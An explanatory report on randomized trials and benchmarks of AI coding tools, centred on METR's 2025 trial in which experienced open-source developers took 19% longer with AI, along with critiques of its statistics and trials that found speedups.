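# Randomized trials of AI coding assistance and what they imply for benchmark gains

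## What coding trials and coding benchmarks measure

AI coding tools use large language models to write, complete or repair code. Researchers measure their usefulness mainly through benchmarks and randomized trials. A benchmark tests an AI system working alone on a fixed set of problems, with a program checking its answers. A randomized trial tests how AI affects people's programming work. Chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks, and researchers compare the results, usually the time the work took.

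In early 2025 these measurements seemed to disagree, though whether they conflict depends on what each one measures. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February, scored 62% on a benchmark of 500 real software problems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of task they can handle. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) rates Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, meaning that the model should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert an hour. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that when METR gave experienced open-source developers access to such models, the developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks, which averaged two hours.

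### How a randomized trial works

Comparing developers who already use AI with developers who don't would reveal little about the tools, because the groups probably also differ in skill, enthusiasm and the projects they work on. Randomized trials assign access to the tool by chance, so the groups differ systematically only in that access, and any difference in results too large to be chance must come from it.

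A trial can randomize people or tasks. A pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomized people. Every participant had eight hours to make the same script run faster and was randomly assigned to work with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its later Fable 5. Everyone does the same job in this design, so the results are directly comparable. But programmers vary a lot in speed, so researchers need many of them to average out the differences. The job also has to be one that a group of strangers can all do, which tends to mean a self-contained exercise.

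Becker and colleagues randomized tasks rather than developers. Each developer listed real work waiting in their own project and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed on that task. This design yielded 246 tasks from 16 developers, and differences between people largely cancel out because each person works under both conditions. However, the result depends on which tasks the developers listed, and something learned on one task can carry over to the next.

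Because the tasks are listed before random assignment, the researchers can time them instead of counting finished tasks or lines of code. Those counts can show a gain even when nobody has done more work, because AI can lead developers to split one task into several or to write longer code that does the same thing.

When AI was allowed, developers could still ignore the tools if they didn't expect them to help, so a trial of this kind measures the effect of having access to them.

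Every such estimate is noisy, since different tasks or a different random assignment would have produced a somewhat different number. Researchers usually report this noise as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon, METR gives an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. The interval is lopsided in minutes but nearly even in ratios, since the top is about 1.8 times the estimate and the estimate is about 1.9 times the bottom. In a trial that compares times with and without AI, if the interval includes zero change, the data are compatible with no effect. The interval covers only sampling noise, so if a study's tasks are unrepresentative, adding more of the same kind narrows the interval without correcting the error.

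### Percentages and factors

Becker and colleagues express their result as a time change:

$$S = \frac{\text{mean time with AI allowed}}{\text{mean time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

$S$ is the fractional change in the time a task takes with AI, so a negative value is a speedup. Other studies report the factor by which AI multiplies a person's speed, which equals $1/(1+S)$. Before they started, the developers in METR's trial forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, a factor of 1/0.76, or 1.32. Their measured time rose by 19%, a factor of 1/1.19, or 0.84.

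Reductions in time and increases in speed are easy to confuse. Taking 24% less time means working 32% faster, and the gap between the two figures widens as effects grow. Taking 50% less time means working twice as fast, and taking 80% less time means working five times as fast.

### From an issue to merged code

The tasks in METR's trial were issues, which are entries in a software project's to-do list, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. Becker and colleagues give an example from pandas, a popular package for data analysis. A user reported that its correlation function sometimes returned values above 1, which no correlation can have. A contributor wrote a fix that clips the result to the range from −1 to 1 and submitted it as a pull request (PR), a proposed change to the repository where the project keeps its code. Another contributor reviewed the PR and asked whether other functions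 needed the same repair. Once the contributor who submitted a PR has dealt with such comments, a maintainer, one of the developers responsible for the repository, merges the change into the main code and the issue closes.

Reviewers consider whether the code works, how fast it runs, and whether it follows the project's style, and large projects can be strict about this. METR's developers therefore recorded their active working time before and after review, until the code was ready to merge, leaving out the days spent waiting for a reviewer. A study that stops timing when the code first passes its tests measures only part of this work, and quite possibly the part where AI helps most.

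### Autocomplete, chat and agents

"AI assistance" has referred to three different products. Autocomplete suggests the next lines while the programmer types. For instance, after the opening line of a function that adds two numbers, it offers the line that returns their sum. Autocomplete was the main form of help from 2021, when GitHub previewed Copilot, until about 2023. With chat, the programmer describes a problem in words and copies the answer into the project. Chat became common after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and was the usual way to get larger pieces of code through 2024.

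A coding agent searches and edits a project's files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, over many steps and with little supervision. Agents became the main form of AI coding assistance during 2025. In June of that year, Brand and Denain already described Cursor, Claude Code and Codex as increasingly popular.

METR's 2025 trial fell in the middle of this change. Becker and colleagues found that developers used the agent in Cursor, an AI-equipped code editor, on 55% of the AI-allowed tasks, used its chat on 48%, and had autocomplete running on most. Trials from 2022 and 2026 have much less in common than their shared label, "AI coding assistance", suggests.

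### How an automated grader scores a fix

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from twelve popular Python repositories. Each problem began as a real issue that somebody fixed in a pull request, which also added or changed tests that check whether the code behaves correctly.

The AI system gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the human-written solution or the tests that came with it. An automated grader then applies the system's changes and runs the tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and tests that passed before, which should still pass if the repair hasn't broken something else. The issue counts as resolved if all of these tests pass, and the score is the share of issues resolved. No human reads the code, so a change can pass every test even if a maintainer would send it back.

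Most of the benchmark's problems are small. According to Brand and Denain, screeners estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the issues and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Only three would take more than four hours. The screeners also removed over two thirds of the original candidates, many of which were vaguely worded or hard to test. Nearly half of the remaining problems come from Django, a web framework. Since all the code is public, models have probably seen much of it in training.

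Benchmark scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. A custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62% to 70% with no change to the model. The headline score measures the model and scaffold together, mostly on short, clearly described repairs in familiar code. The developers in METR's trial worked on longer tasks, in repositories that averaged over a million lines.

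### How a time horizon follows from human working times

Percentage scores are hard to compare across benchmarks, and they stop being informative as they approach 100%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon as a common scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks that take people from a second to 30 hours. For example, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies to run on graphics chips, ideally 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

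Skilled professionals then attempted most of the tasks, over 800 attempts in all. The average time of the successful ones (a geometric mean, which dampens extreme values) became the task's length. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI agent made about eight attempts at every task, each counted as a success or a failure, and the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

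Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than at 50%, which would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 10 to 15 minutes. If its success rate keeps falling with task length at the pace this implies, the model has roughly a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on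 another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people when they complete a task.

The choice of people whose times define the time-horizon scale matters at least as much for the puzzle. They had the relevant skills but had never seen the particular code, much like new hires. When Kwa and colleagues timed a small set of METR's own pull requests, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers, and the performance of AI agents was in line with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a maintainer would take 3 to 12 minutes to do an hour of contractor work. The developers in the 2025 trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, so their two-hour tasks might have taken an outsider days, and hours in the trial are not directly comparable to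 hours on the time-horizon scale.

Equal ratios on the time-horizon scale aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes it harder to interpret the trend in time horizons, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months since 2023.

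The estimates have also become less precise for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks in the suite were still hard enough to tell the strongest models apart.

### Why evaluators of AI risk time programmers

METR studies catastrophic risks from AI, and Becker and colleagues told participants in their instructions why it also measures how fast open-source developers work. AI research is largely writing software, so if AI makes that work much faster, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up the next round. This feedback loop could advance AI faster than efforts to keep it safe. METR considers benchmarks weak evidence on this point because they are artificial and models soon reach the top scores. A trial has no maximum score,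 and it takes into account that a person can help when an AI tool gets stuck.

Faster coding may not lead to faster research, because researchers must also choose what to try and wait for experiments to run. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the whole process inside one company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

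The coding agents of late 2026 are far stronger than the tools in the 2025 trial. By April, METR had evidence of agents completing some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Agents do less well where no program can check the answer, and METR rates even newer models such as Opus 5.5 as only borderline at designing evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those of the tasks OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time in the company's own work.

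## The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

Becker and colleagues reported a 19% slowdown in July 2025. Most of the work behind that result took place in February and March, mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected a speedup, as had the outside experts METR consulted. Becker told McKenzie in the interview *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* that he had expected one too and found the first data hard to believe. The team then watched many hours of screen recordings to check whether something had gone wrong with the experiment.

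### Developers and projects

METR wanted to study people doing their normal work on code they knew well. It recruited through its own contacts, online programming forums and GitHub, where it searched for recently active contributors to popular projects. Fifty-one people filled in a survey, and METR selected about 20 who had contributed substantially to their projects and had time to take part. Several left early, and METR discarded the work of two developers whose projects stopped development and of one who repeatedly used AI when the rules forbade it, leaving 16 developers.

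These developers typically had over a decade of experience. They had contributed an average of 1,500 commits, or saved sets of changes, to their projects over about five years. The 14 projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library; the main compiler for the programming language Haskell; and jsdom, which imitates a web browser in JavaScript. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, but one project with 8 million lines raised that average considerably. Eight had 400,000 lines or fewer, and the smallest had about 30,000.

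METR paid the developers $150 an hour and offered them subscriptions to Cursor Pro. Nearly all (93%) had used tools like ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. In a half-hour call, each developer had to show that they could get Cursor's agent to change a file in their own project, and that they could accept and undo the change.

### From task list to time report

Each developer first listed at least ten tasks, ideally enough for 20 to 40 hours of work. METR asked them to split larger tasks into pieces of two hours or less where possible. About half of the tasks weren't on the project's public to-do list, but all were work the developers wanted to contribute.

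Developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned the task to allow or disallow AI. When AI was disallowed, developers could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but they could still use search engines.

Developers did the tasks in whatever order they liked, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long they worked on each task before and after review.

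One task came from stdlib, a JavaScript library with a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function treated the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned to the condition without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes, with no further work after review.

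### Why the estimate is 19% and not 34%

Of the 246 completed tasks, 136 allowed AI and 110 didn't. A fair coin produces a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. On average, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer than the others. But developers had forecast that, even without AI, these tasks would take 116 minutes, compared with 106 minutes for the others. That difference in forecasts easily arises by chance, but it makes AI look worse than it is.

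Becker and colleagues corrected for it with a regression, which in effect compares tasks with the same forecast:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The constant $\alpha$ sets the baseline, $\delta$ measures how steeply actual times rise with forecasts, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains unexplained. Adding $\beta$ to the logarithm of a time multiplies the time itself by $e^{\beta}$, so the time change is

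$$S = e^{\beta} - 1.$$

A $\beta$ of about 0.17 gives the slowdown of 19%.

The correction works because the developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer, even though they were wrong about the effect of AI. On tasks without AI, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59. The developers made their forecasts before the random assignment, so the assignment can't have influenced the forecasts.

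The AI-allowed tasks had forecasts about 9% longer, which roughly accounts for most of the difference between 34% and 19%. Dividing 1.34 by 1.09 leaves a slowdown of about 23%. Much of the rest probably comes from the logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very long tasks.

The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 39% slowdown, according to METR (2026). The estimate is about 2.2 standard errors from zero on the logarithmic scale, so the interval only narrowly excludes zero. The trial is decent evidence that AI slowed these developers down but weak evidence about how much, because a slowdown too small to notice fits the data about as well as one twice the estimate.

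The result doesn't depend much on the details of the analysis. METR had assigned 25 early tasks by a different random method, and leaving them out gives a slowdown of 20%. For 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study, the researchers filled in the average time spent after review. When they instead assumed that these tasks needed another hour in one condition and none in the other, the estimate was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour. The AI-allowed tasks also took longer at nearly every point in the distribution, so the slowdown doesn't come from a few extremely slow tasks. However, all these checks reuse the same tasks, so they can't rule out that the result was due to chance.

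### Where the time went

To see how AI changed the work, METR had people label 128 screen recordings, which covered 143 hours, or 29% of all the time developers spent. The labelers sorted what the developer was doing into 27 categories, at a resolution of about ten seconds. METR then removed recordings with technical faults, forbidden AI use or large discrepancies with the reported time, which left 74 recordings covering 84 hours.

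With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading and searching for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and they were idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. If these shares hold for the whole trial, waiting alone does not explain the result, because eliminating it would still leave a slowdown of about 14%.

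The extra idle time may be partly a side effect of waiting. Ruben Bloom, who took part in the trial, described a habit of opening social media while a prompt was running and staying there long after it had finished. Bloom was more disciplined during the study, as many people probably are when their screen is being recorded. Another participant, Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, found that the recording discouraged distraction on both kinds of task.

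The recordings aren't a random sample, because the labelers started with the shorter ones and many developers didn't record small changes they made after review. The percentages may therefore be inaccurate for longer tasks, where an agent has more chances to go wrong.

### Twenty-one candidate causes

Becker and colleagues looked for explanations for the slowdown in the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. In the first version of their paper, they considered 20 possible causes and found supporting evidence for five, unclear evidence for nine and evidence against six. They added biased recruitment to the unclear group in a later version.

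| Evidence | Candidate causes |
|---|---|
| Supports a contribution (5) | Over-optimism about AI; familiarity with the code; large and complex repositories; low AI reliability; unwritten knowledge of the project |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; AI making tasks bigger; order of work; biased recruitment; trading speed for ease; poorer first submissions; below-average skill with AI tools; waiting for AI; failure to get the best out of the models |
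| Against a contribution (6) | Unfamiliar editor; cheating or too little use of AI; abandoned tasks; choice of time measure; choice of statistical method; outdated models |

The researchers warn against relying heavily on any one of these judgments. The trial was barely large enough to detect an overall effect, and comparisons within it use even fewer tasks.

Over-optimism matters because developers could always work without AI. If they had noticed it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it, and the slowdown should have shrunk toward zero. But in the labeled recordings, they worked without AI on only 16% of the AI-allowed tasks. Even afterward they believed it had saved them time, which may have led them to overuse it. This would explain why they kept using AI, but not why working with it took longer.

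Low reliability is the most direct explanation for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and often spent time testing or editing a change before rejecting it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the work and solved it by hand. Accepted changes also took work. Every developer reported having to modify AI-generated code, 56% often had to make major changes, and 75% read every line. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that AI wasted time, since a developer may be able to reject a bad suggestion in seconds, but combined with the time spent reviewing, it helps explain the slowdown.

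Part of the evidence on familiarity comes from a comparison within the trial. For about half of the tasks, developers had rated their experience with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and could do from memory, and it was more useful where they lacked experience. One developer was using Git hooks for the first time (these are scripts that run automatically at certain points in saving or sharing code) and estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. People who have worked on a project for five years rarely need that kind of help, and they often work so fast that AI can save them little time.

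The evidence that the repositories' size and complexity contributed to the slowdown is mostly what developers told METR. One said that AI had made odd changes elsewhere in the code, which took time to find and remove, and that it introduced as many errors as it fixed. Becker and colleagues also point out that trials with smaller, newly written programs found speedups, but those trials differed in many other ways, including the people and the AI models.

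The last supported cause is developers' unwritten knowledge. One developer compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where a change belongs. Another knew that a particular line had to stay for an unusual case of backward compatibility, but found this hard to explain to the model. When METR had agents work on their own, they had a related problem. They often got the main function right but didn't meet all of a project's requirements.

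Agents missed some of these conventions even when they were visible in the code. Denicola asked Cursor's agent to write large numbers of tests for jsdom. Neighboring folders were full of examples, but the agent left out the link to the bug that each test covered and invented new things to test instead of reproducing the reported bug. On another task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that isn't in the web specification, probably because older parts of the specification have similar ones. A developer could let such things go in a small new project, but Denicola had to check everything because jsdom has a million lines of code and other people depend on it.

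Several of the factors whose effects are unclear could also have contributed to the slowdown. Developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the study. Denicola found that getting an agent to write repetitive tests felt like a game and was more fun than writing them by hand, but probably no faster. AI may also have led developers to do more than the task required. They wrote more code with it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if the extra work had contributed to the slowdown. Pull requests written with AI needed an average of 15 minutes of work after review, compared with 9 for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

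The evidence against the rejected causes is stronger. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI, so an unfamiliar editor can't be the main reason. Outdated models can't be the main reason either, because in the labeled recordings with AI allowed, developers used some version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on over half of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%, both among the best coding models available at the time.

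### Sixteen developers

The trial's 246 tasks came from only sixteen people, so it is unclear how much they can establish. In *Are developers finally out of a job*, Recht (2025) objected to calling the study a randomized controlled trial because it had no separate control group. This is partly a dispute about words, since METR randomized tasks and the tasks without AI served as the controls. Recht also criticized the statistical model, which assumes that AI multiplies everyone's time by the same factor and that the unexplained part of one task's time is independent of the next task's. Neither assumption is literally true, and Recht concluded that the error bars were "made up".

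Even if the first assumption fails and AI helps some developers but hinders others, random assignment means the regression still gives a reasonable estimate of the average effect on the logarithm of time. Converting this into a change in average time requires further assumptions. If AI makes times more variable as well as longer, with some tasks going very well and others very badly, $e^{\beta}$ understates how much the average rises.

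Recht would have preferred a simple table of average times and their spread. The plain averages make AI look worse, giving the 34% slowdown, but they ignore the difference in difficulty. Recht asked METR to release the data so that others could try their own methods, and METR has since done so. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, offers the data to statistics students for this purpose.

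A more serious problem is that the tasks may not be independent. If some developers work much better with AI than others, 15 tasks from one person provide less information than single tasks from 15 people. Becker and colleagues recalculated the interval using methods that allow for similarities between one developer's tasks, and most gave similar results. One method, which repeatedly resampled developers and then each developer's tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval started at 2%, so a slightly wider one could include zero.

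None of these intervals accounts for how the result might have differed with another team, other developers and other projects. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* tries to account for this by estimating how much results typically differ between randomized trials of the same question, using collections of medical and economic studies, and applying that estimate to METR's trial. This is a sensible way to interpret a single surprising result, although nobody knows whether the results of coding trials differ about as much as those of medical trials.

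Results for individual developers are far too noisy to interpret on their own. METR's estimate for Bloom ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup. The estimates showed a slowdown for about three quarters of the developers. Quentin Anthony was at the other extreme, completing tasks 38% faster with AI, according to *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that Anthony chooses different models for different jobs and prefers to access them directly rather than through an editor. Those habits may have helped, but with 16 noisy estimates, at least one developer was likely to show a large speedup by chance.

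Denicola also wondered whether luck had affected the results. With AI allowed, an investigation of slow tests expected to take 30 minutes took 4 hours 7 minutes, and a batch of test-writing expected to take an hour took 4 hours 20 minutes. But estimates for tasks without AI were also wrong, in both directions. A bug fix expected to take 20 minutes took 6, and a change to the testing system expected to take 60 minutes took 90. Denicola decided to trust the average over many tasks more than an attempt to reconstruct what might have happened on any one of them.

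### Practice with Cursor

Mowshowitz considers the developers' lack of practice with the tools by far the strongest objection to the study. More than half of them had never used Cursor before, and chatting with ChatGPT may not prepare someone well to direct an agent. If the tools take a long time to learn, METR mostly measured how beginners perform with them.

The data offer little evidence that the slowdown shrank as developers gained experience with Cursor, at least over the first few dozen hours. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks from each developer made no clear difference either. When Becker and colleagues grouped tasks by the developer's total hours with Cursor, they saw no improvement over the first 50 hours.

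METR initially found a speedup of about 25% for the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, which critics could take as a sign that developers get faster with AI after enough practice. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. This developer was slower with AI, and including their tasks moves the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero. That is still better than the overall result, but two developers are too few to show whether experience made the difference.

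A statistical adviser to METR, replying to *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, added that 14 of the 16 developers rated their own skill with Cursor as average or better by the end. The recordings are better evidence than these self-ratings, which are weak evidence in a trial where people misjudged the same tool's effect. Becker told McKenzie that the developers used AI reasonably and that the recordings showed no obvious ways to get much more out of it. Denicola, who had little experience with agents, also thought that the training was sufficient and that agent mode wasn't hard to learn.

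But learning to use an agent may involve more than writing better prompts. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter argued that much of the skill lies in preparing a project for AI, for example by writing down its conventions in a file that the agent reads every time. Developers who were timing individual tasks had little reason to do this. Denicola, for example, wrote no such rules for jsdom because he thought they wouldn't be worth the effort for nine AI-allowed tasks on a few weekends. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a team reorganizes a project around AI, and 50 hours of ordinary use might not either.

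### Choice and order of tasks

Random assignment can't make the tasks representative of everything developers do. Bloom withheld some tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Bloom also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to turn into well-defined tasks, even though AI might have helped more with them. If other developers did the same, the trial missed some of the work where AI was most useful. The 19% figure could still be right for the tasks in the trial.

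Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were smaller than usual because they had asked developers to split up longer ones. They aren't sure whether this made the measured slowdown larger or smaller, since AI tends to do better on short, well-defined tasks, but so do experts. The trial also left out other parts of a maintainer's job, such as reviewing code and discussing designs.

A similar problem may have affected recruitment, because people who depend on AI have good reason to turn down a study that takes it away for half of their work. Nobody raised this with METR during recruitment, but one participant said afterward that, for this reason, they would probably not take part again.

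Dropping tasks after random assignment could make the two groups unequal. For example, developers might skip the hardest tasks when they couldn't use AI, leaving only easy ones in that group. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. Those who finished everything had a slowdown of 21%, so the unfinished tasks can't explain much of the result. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because a task turned out to be too hard, and told METR that the ban on AI wasn't the reason.

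The effect of task order is harder to check. METR randomly assigned which tasks allowed AI, but developers chose when to do them. Recht notes that people tire over a series of tasks and get faster with practice. If a developer saved the AI-allowed tasks for the end of the day, fatigue would slow those tasks and make AI look worse. Something they learned from AI on one task could also speed up a later task without it, which would again make AI look worse.

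If developers ignored the AI condition when choosing the order of their tasks, fatigue and practice would mostly add noise. They would bias the result only if the AI-allowed tasks tended to come earlier or later than the others. Denicola's list shows tasks in the order they were worked on. Seven of the first 12 allowed AI, but only two of the last seven did. This could easily be chance, and the effect on the times is unknown. No developer reported ordering tasks by condition, but Becker and colleagues don't claim to have ruled it out.

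### Reported time

The main analysis relies on developers' own reports of how long they worked. The same developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, but reporting how long a task took just after finishing it is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under different conditions. The recordings confirm the reported slowdown. On tasks with usable recordings, AI-allowed work took 25% longer by video length and 24% longer by the developers' reports.

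Some critics worried that hourly pay encouraged developers to work slowly. But developers were paid hourly both with and without AI, so this would explain the slowdown only if AI made stalling easier or more tempting. METR had considered paying bonuses for completed tasks, but expected developers to respond by splitting up tasks or lowering their standards. Bloom, whose pay went to an employer, had too much other work to want to prolong the tasks.

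Developers also knew they were in a study of AI, and several said this sometimes led them to use it where it wasn't productive. Those who reported using AI as they normally would had a somewhat smaller slowdown than those who reported experimenting or using it as much as possible, but the trial was too small to establish a difference. In 3 of 54 labeled recordings, developers used AI on tasks where it was forbidden, which is probably too rare to matter much.

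### Limits the authors set

METR (2025) considered not calling the result a slowdown and presenting only the gap between what developers expected and what happened. There was a good case for this, because the gap is much more certain than the slowdown. Even at the favorable end of the interval, developers would have taken 2% longer with AI, while they had forecast a 24% reduction in time.

Becker and colleagues studied experts working on mature projects with high standards, and they don't claim that AI slowed down most developers in early 2025. They consider large speedups plausible in small new projects and in unfamiliar code. Becker described the setting to McKenzie as "extremely weird" and thought its unusual features drove the result. Even within the trial, some developers were probably faster with AI.

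They also don't claim that the AI models of the time were incapable of helping these developers. Cursor typically had the model write no more than a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) per request, and a system that generated many attempts and picked the best might have done better. Several agents working on different tasks at once might also have done better, and Denicola considered this the more promising approach. The developers in the trial could switch between tasks, but Denicola worked on one at a time, and tools for delegating work to many agents were only just appearing.

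The authors expected better models to change the result, perhaps soon. After the study came out, Bloom found newer models such as Claude Opus 4 so much more capable that a slowdown had become hard to believe, and warned against citing the result even three months later. By February 2026, METR also thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, though its follow-up trial couldn't establish by how much.

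## Trials that found developers working faster

Most other randomized trials of AI coding tools suggest a speedup, including trials with much weaker models than METR's developers used. They also differ from METR's trial in who took part, what the participants worked on and when their work counted as finished. Some timed people on a set exercise, while the largest counted the changes developers completed at their jobs.

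### Timed exercises

The best-known speedup comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). For an experiment in May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write the same toy web server in JavaScript. The program took a request as text, not over a real network, and returned the correct response, such as the contents of a file, or a 404 error if the file didn't exist.

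Forty-five of the freelancers were randomly assigned access to Copilot's autocomplete. Completion time was measured from when a participant received a copy of the project to when the code first passed all 12 tests, which participants could read but not change. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, so the trial is good evidence that Copilot sped up this task, but the size of the speedup is very uncertain. Four people took more than five hours, all of them without Copilot, and the result still holds when the researchers exclude them.

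The averages also leave out the 25 people who didn't finish, 10 with Copilot and 15 without. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not necessarily the finishers. If some weaker programmers finished only because they had Copilot, they probably raised the Copilot group's average time, and the true speedup is larger. But nobody knows how long the dropouts would have taken.

In the summer of 2024, Google gave its engineers a more realistic task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, randomly assigned 96 of them to work with or without three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and a box for requesting edits in plain English. Participants started from ten files with 474 lines of unfamiliar code and added a service that records messages from a fictional product. They had to navigate Google's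 internal systems and update the tests and configuration, and the task was complete when all tests passed.

The engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others averaged. The researchers used a logarithmic scale for their main analysis, and on that scale the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.038).

The time saving stops being statistically significant when the analysis controls for differences between the engineers. By chance, 44% of the AI group normally coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and engineers who coded that much were about a third faster. Controlling for this and other characteristics gives the paper's best estimate, a 21% reduction in time, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. Controlling only for knowledge of the programming language and the type of task gives a 26% reduction. All these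 estimates favor AI, but the trial was too small to show whether the gain was large, modest or close to zero.

### Handing the code to another developer

A trial that measures time only until the tests pass could miss problems for whoever works on the code next. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, looked for such problems in a late 2024 trial with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a web application for finding recipes, about half with AI. In the second, 75 other people each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

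Only the second phase was a randomized trial. In the first, the researchers gave AI to people who already used it and preferred to work that way. The AI group's median time was 30.7% lower, but this may partly reflect unmeasured differences between the groups. The AI group also included more beginners in Java, the application's programming language, which would tend to make it slower.

In the second phase, people who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who extended code written without AI. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.56), and its interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Both groups produced code of similar quality.

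This is mildly reassuring, but the trial could reliably detect only large effects. Its time measurements are also rough. About half the participants didn't finish in one sitting, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with participants' own estimates to the nearest half hour. The trial tested only one round of changes to a small application, so it can't show what happens to a project after years of AI-assisted work.

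### Ordinary work at three companies

The largest trials took place during developers' normal work. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed experiments from 2022 and 2023 at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams before the rest. The outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

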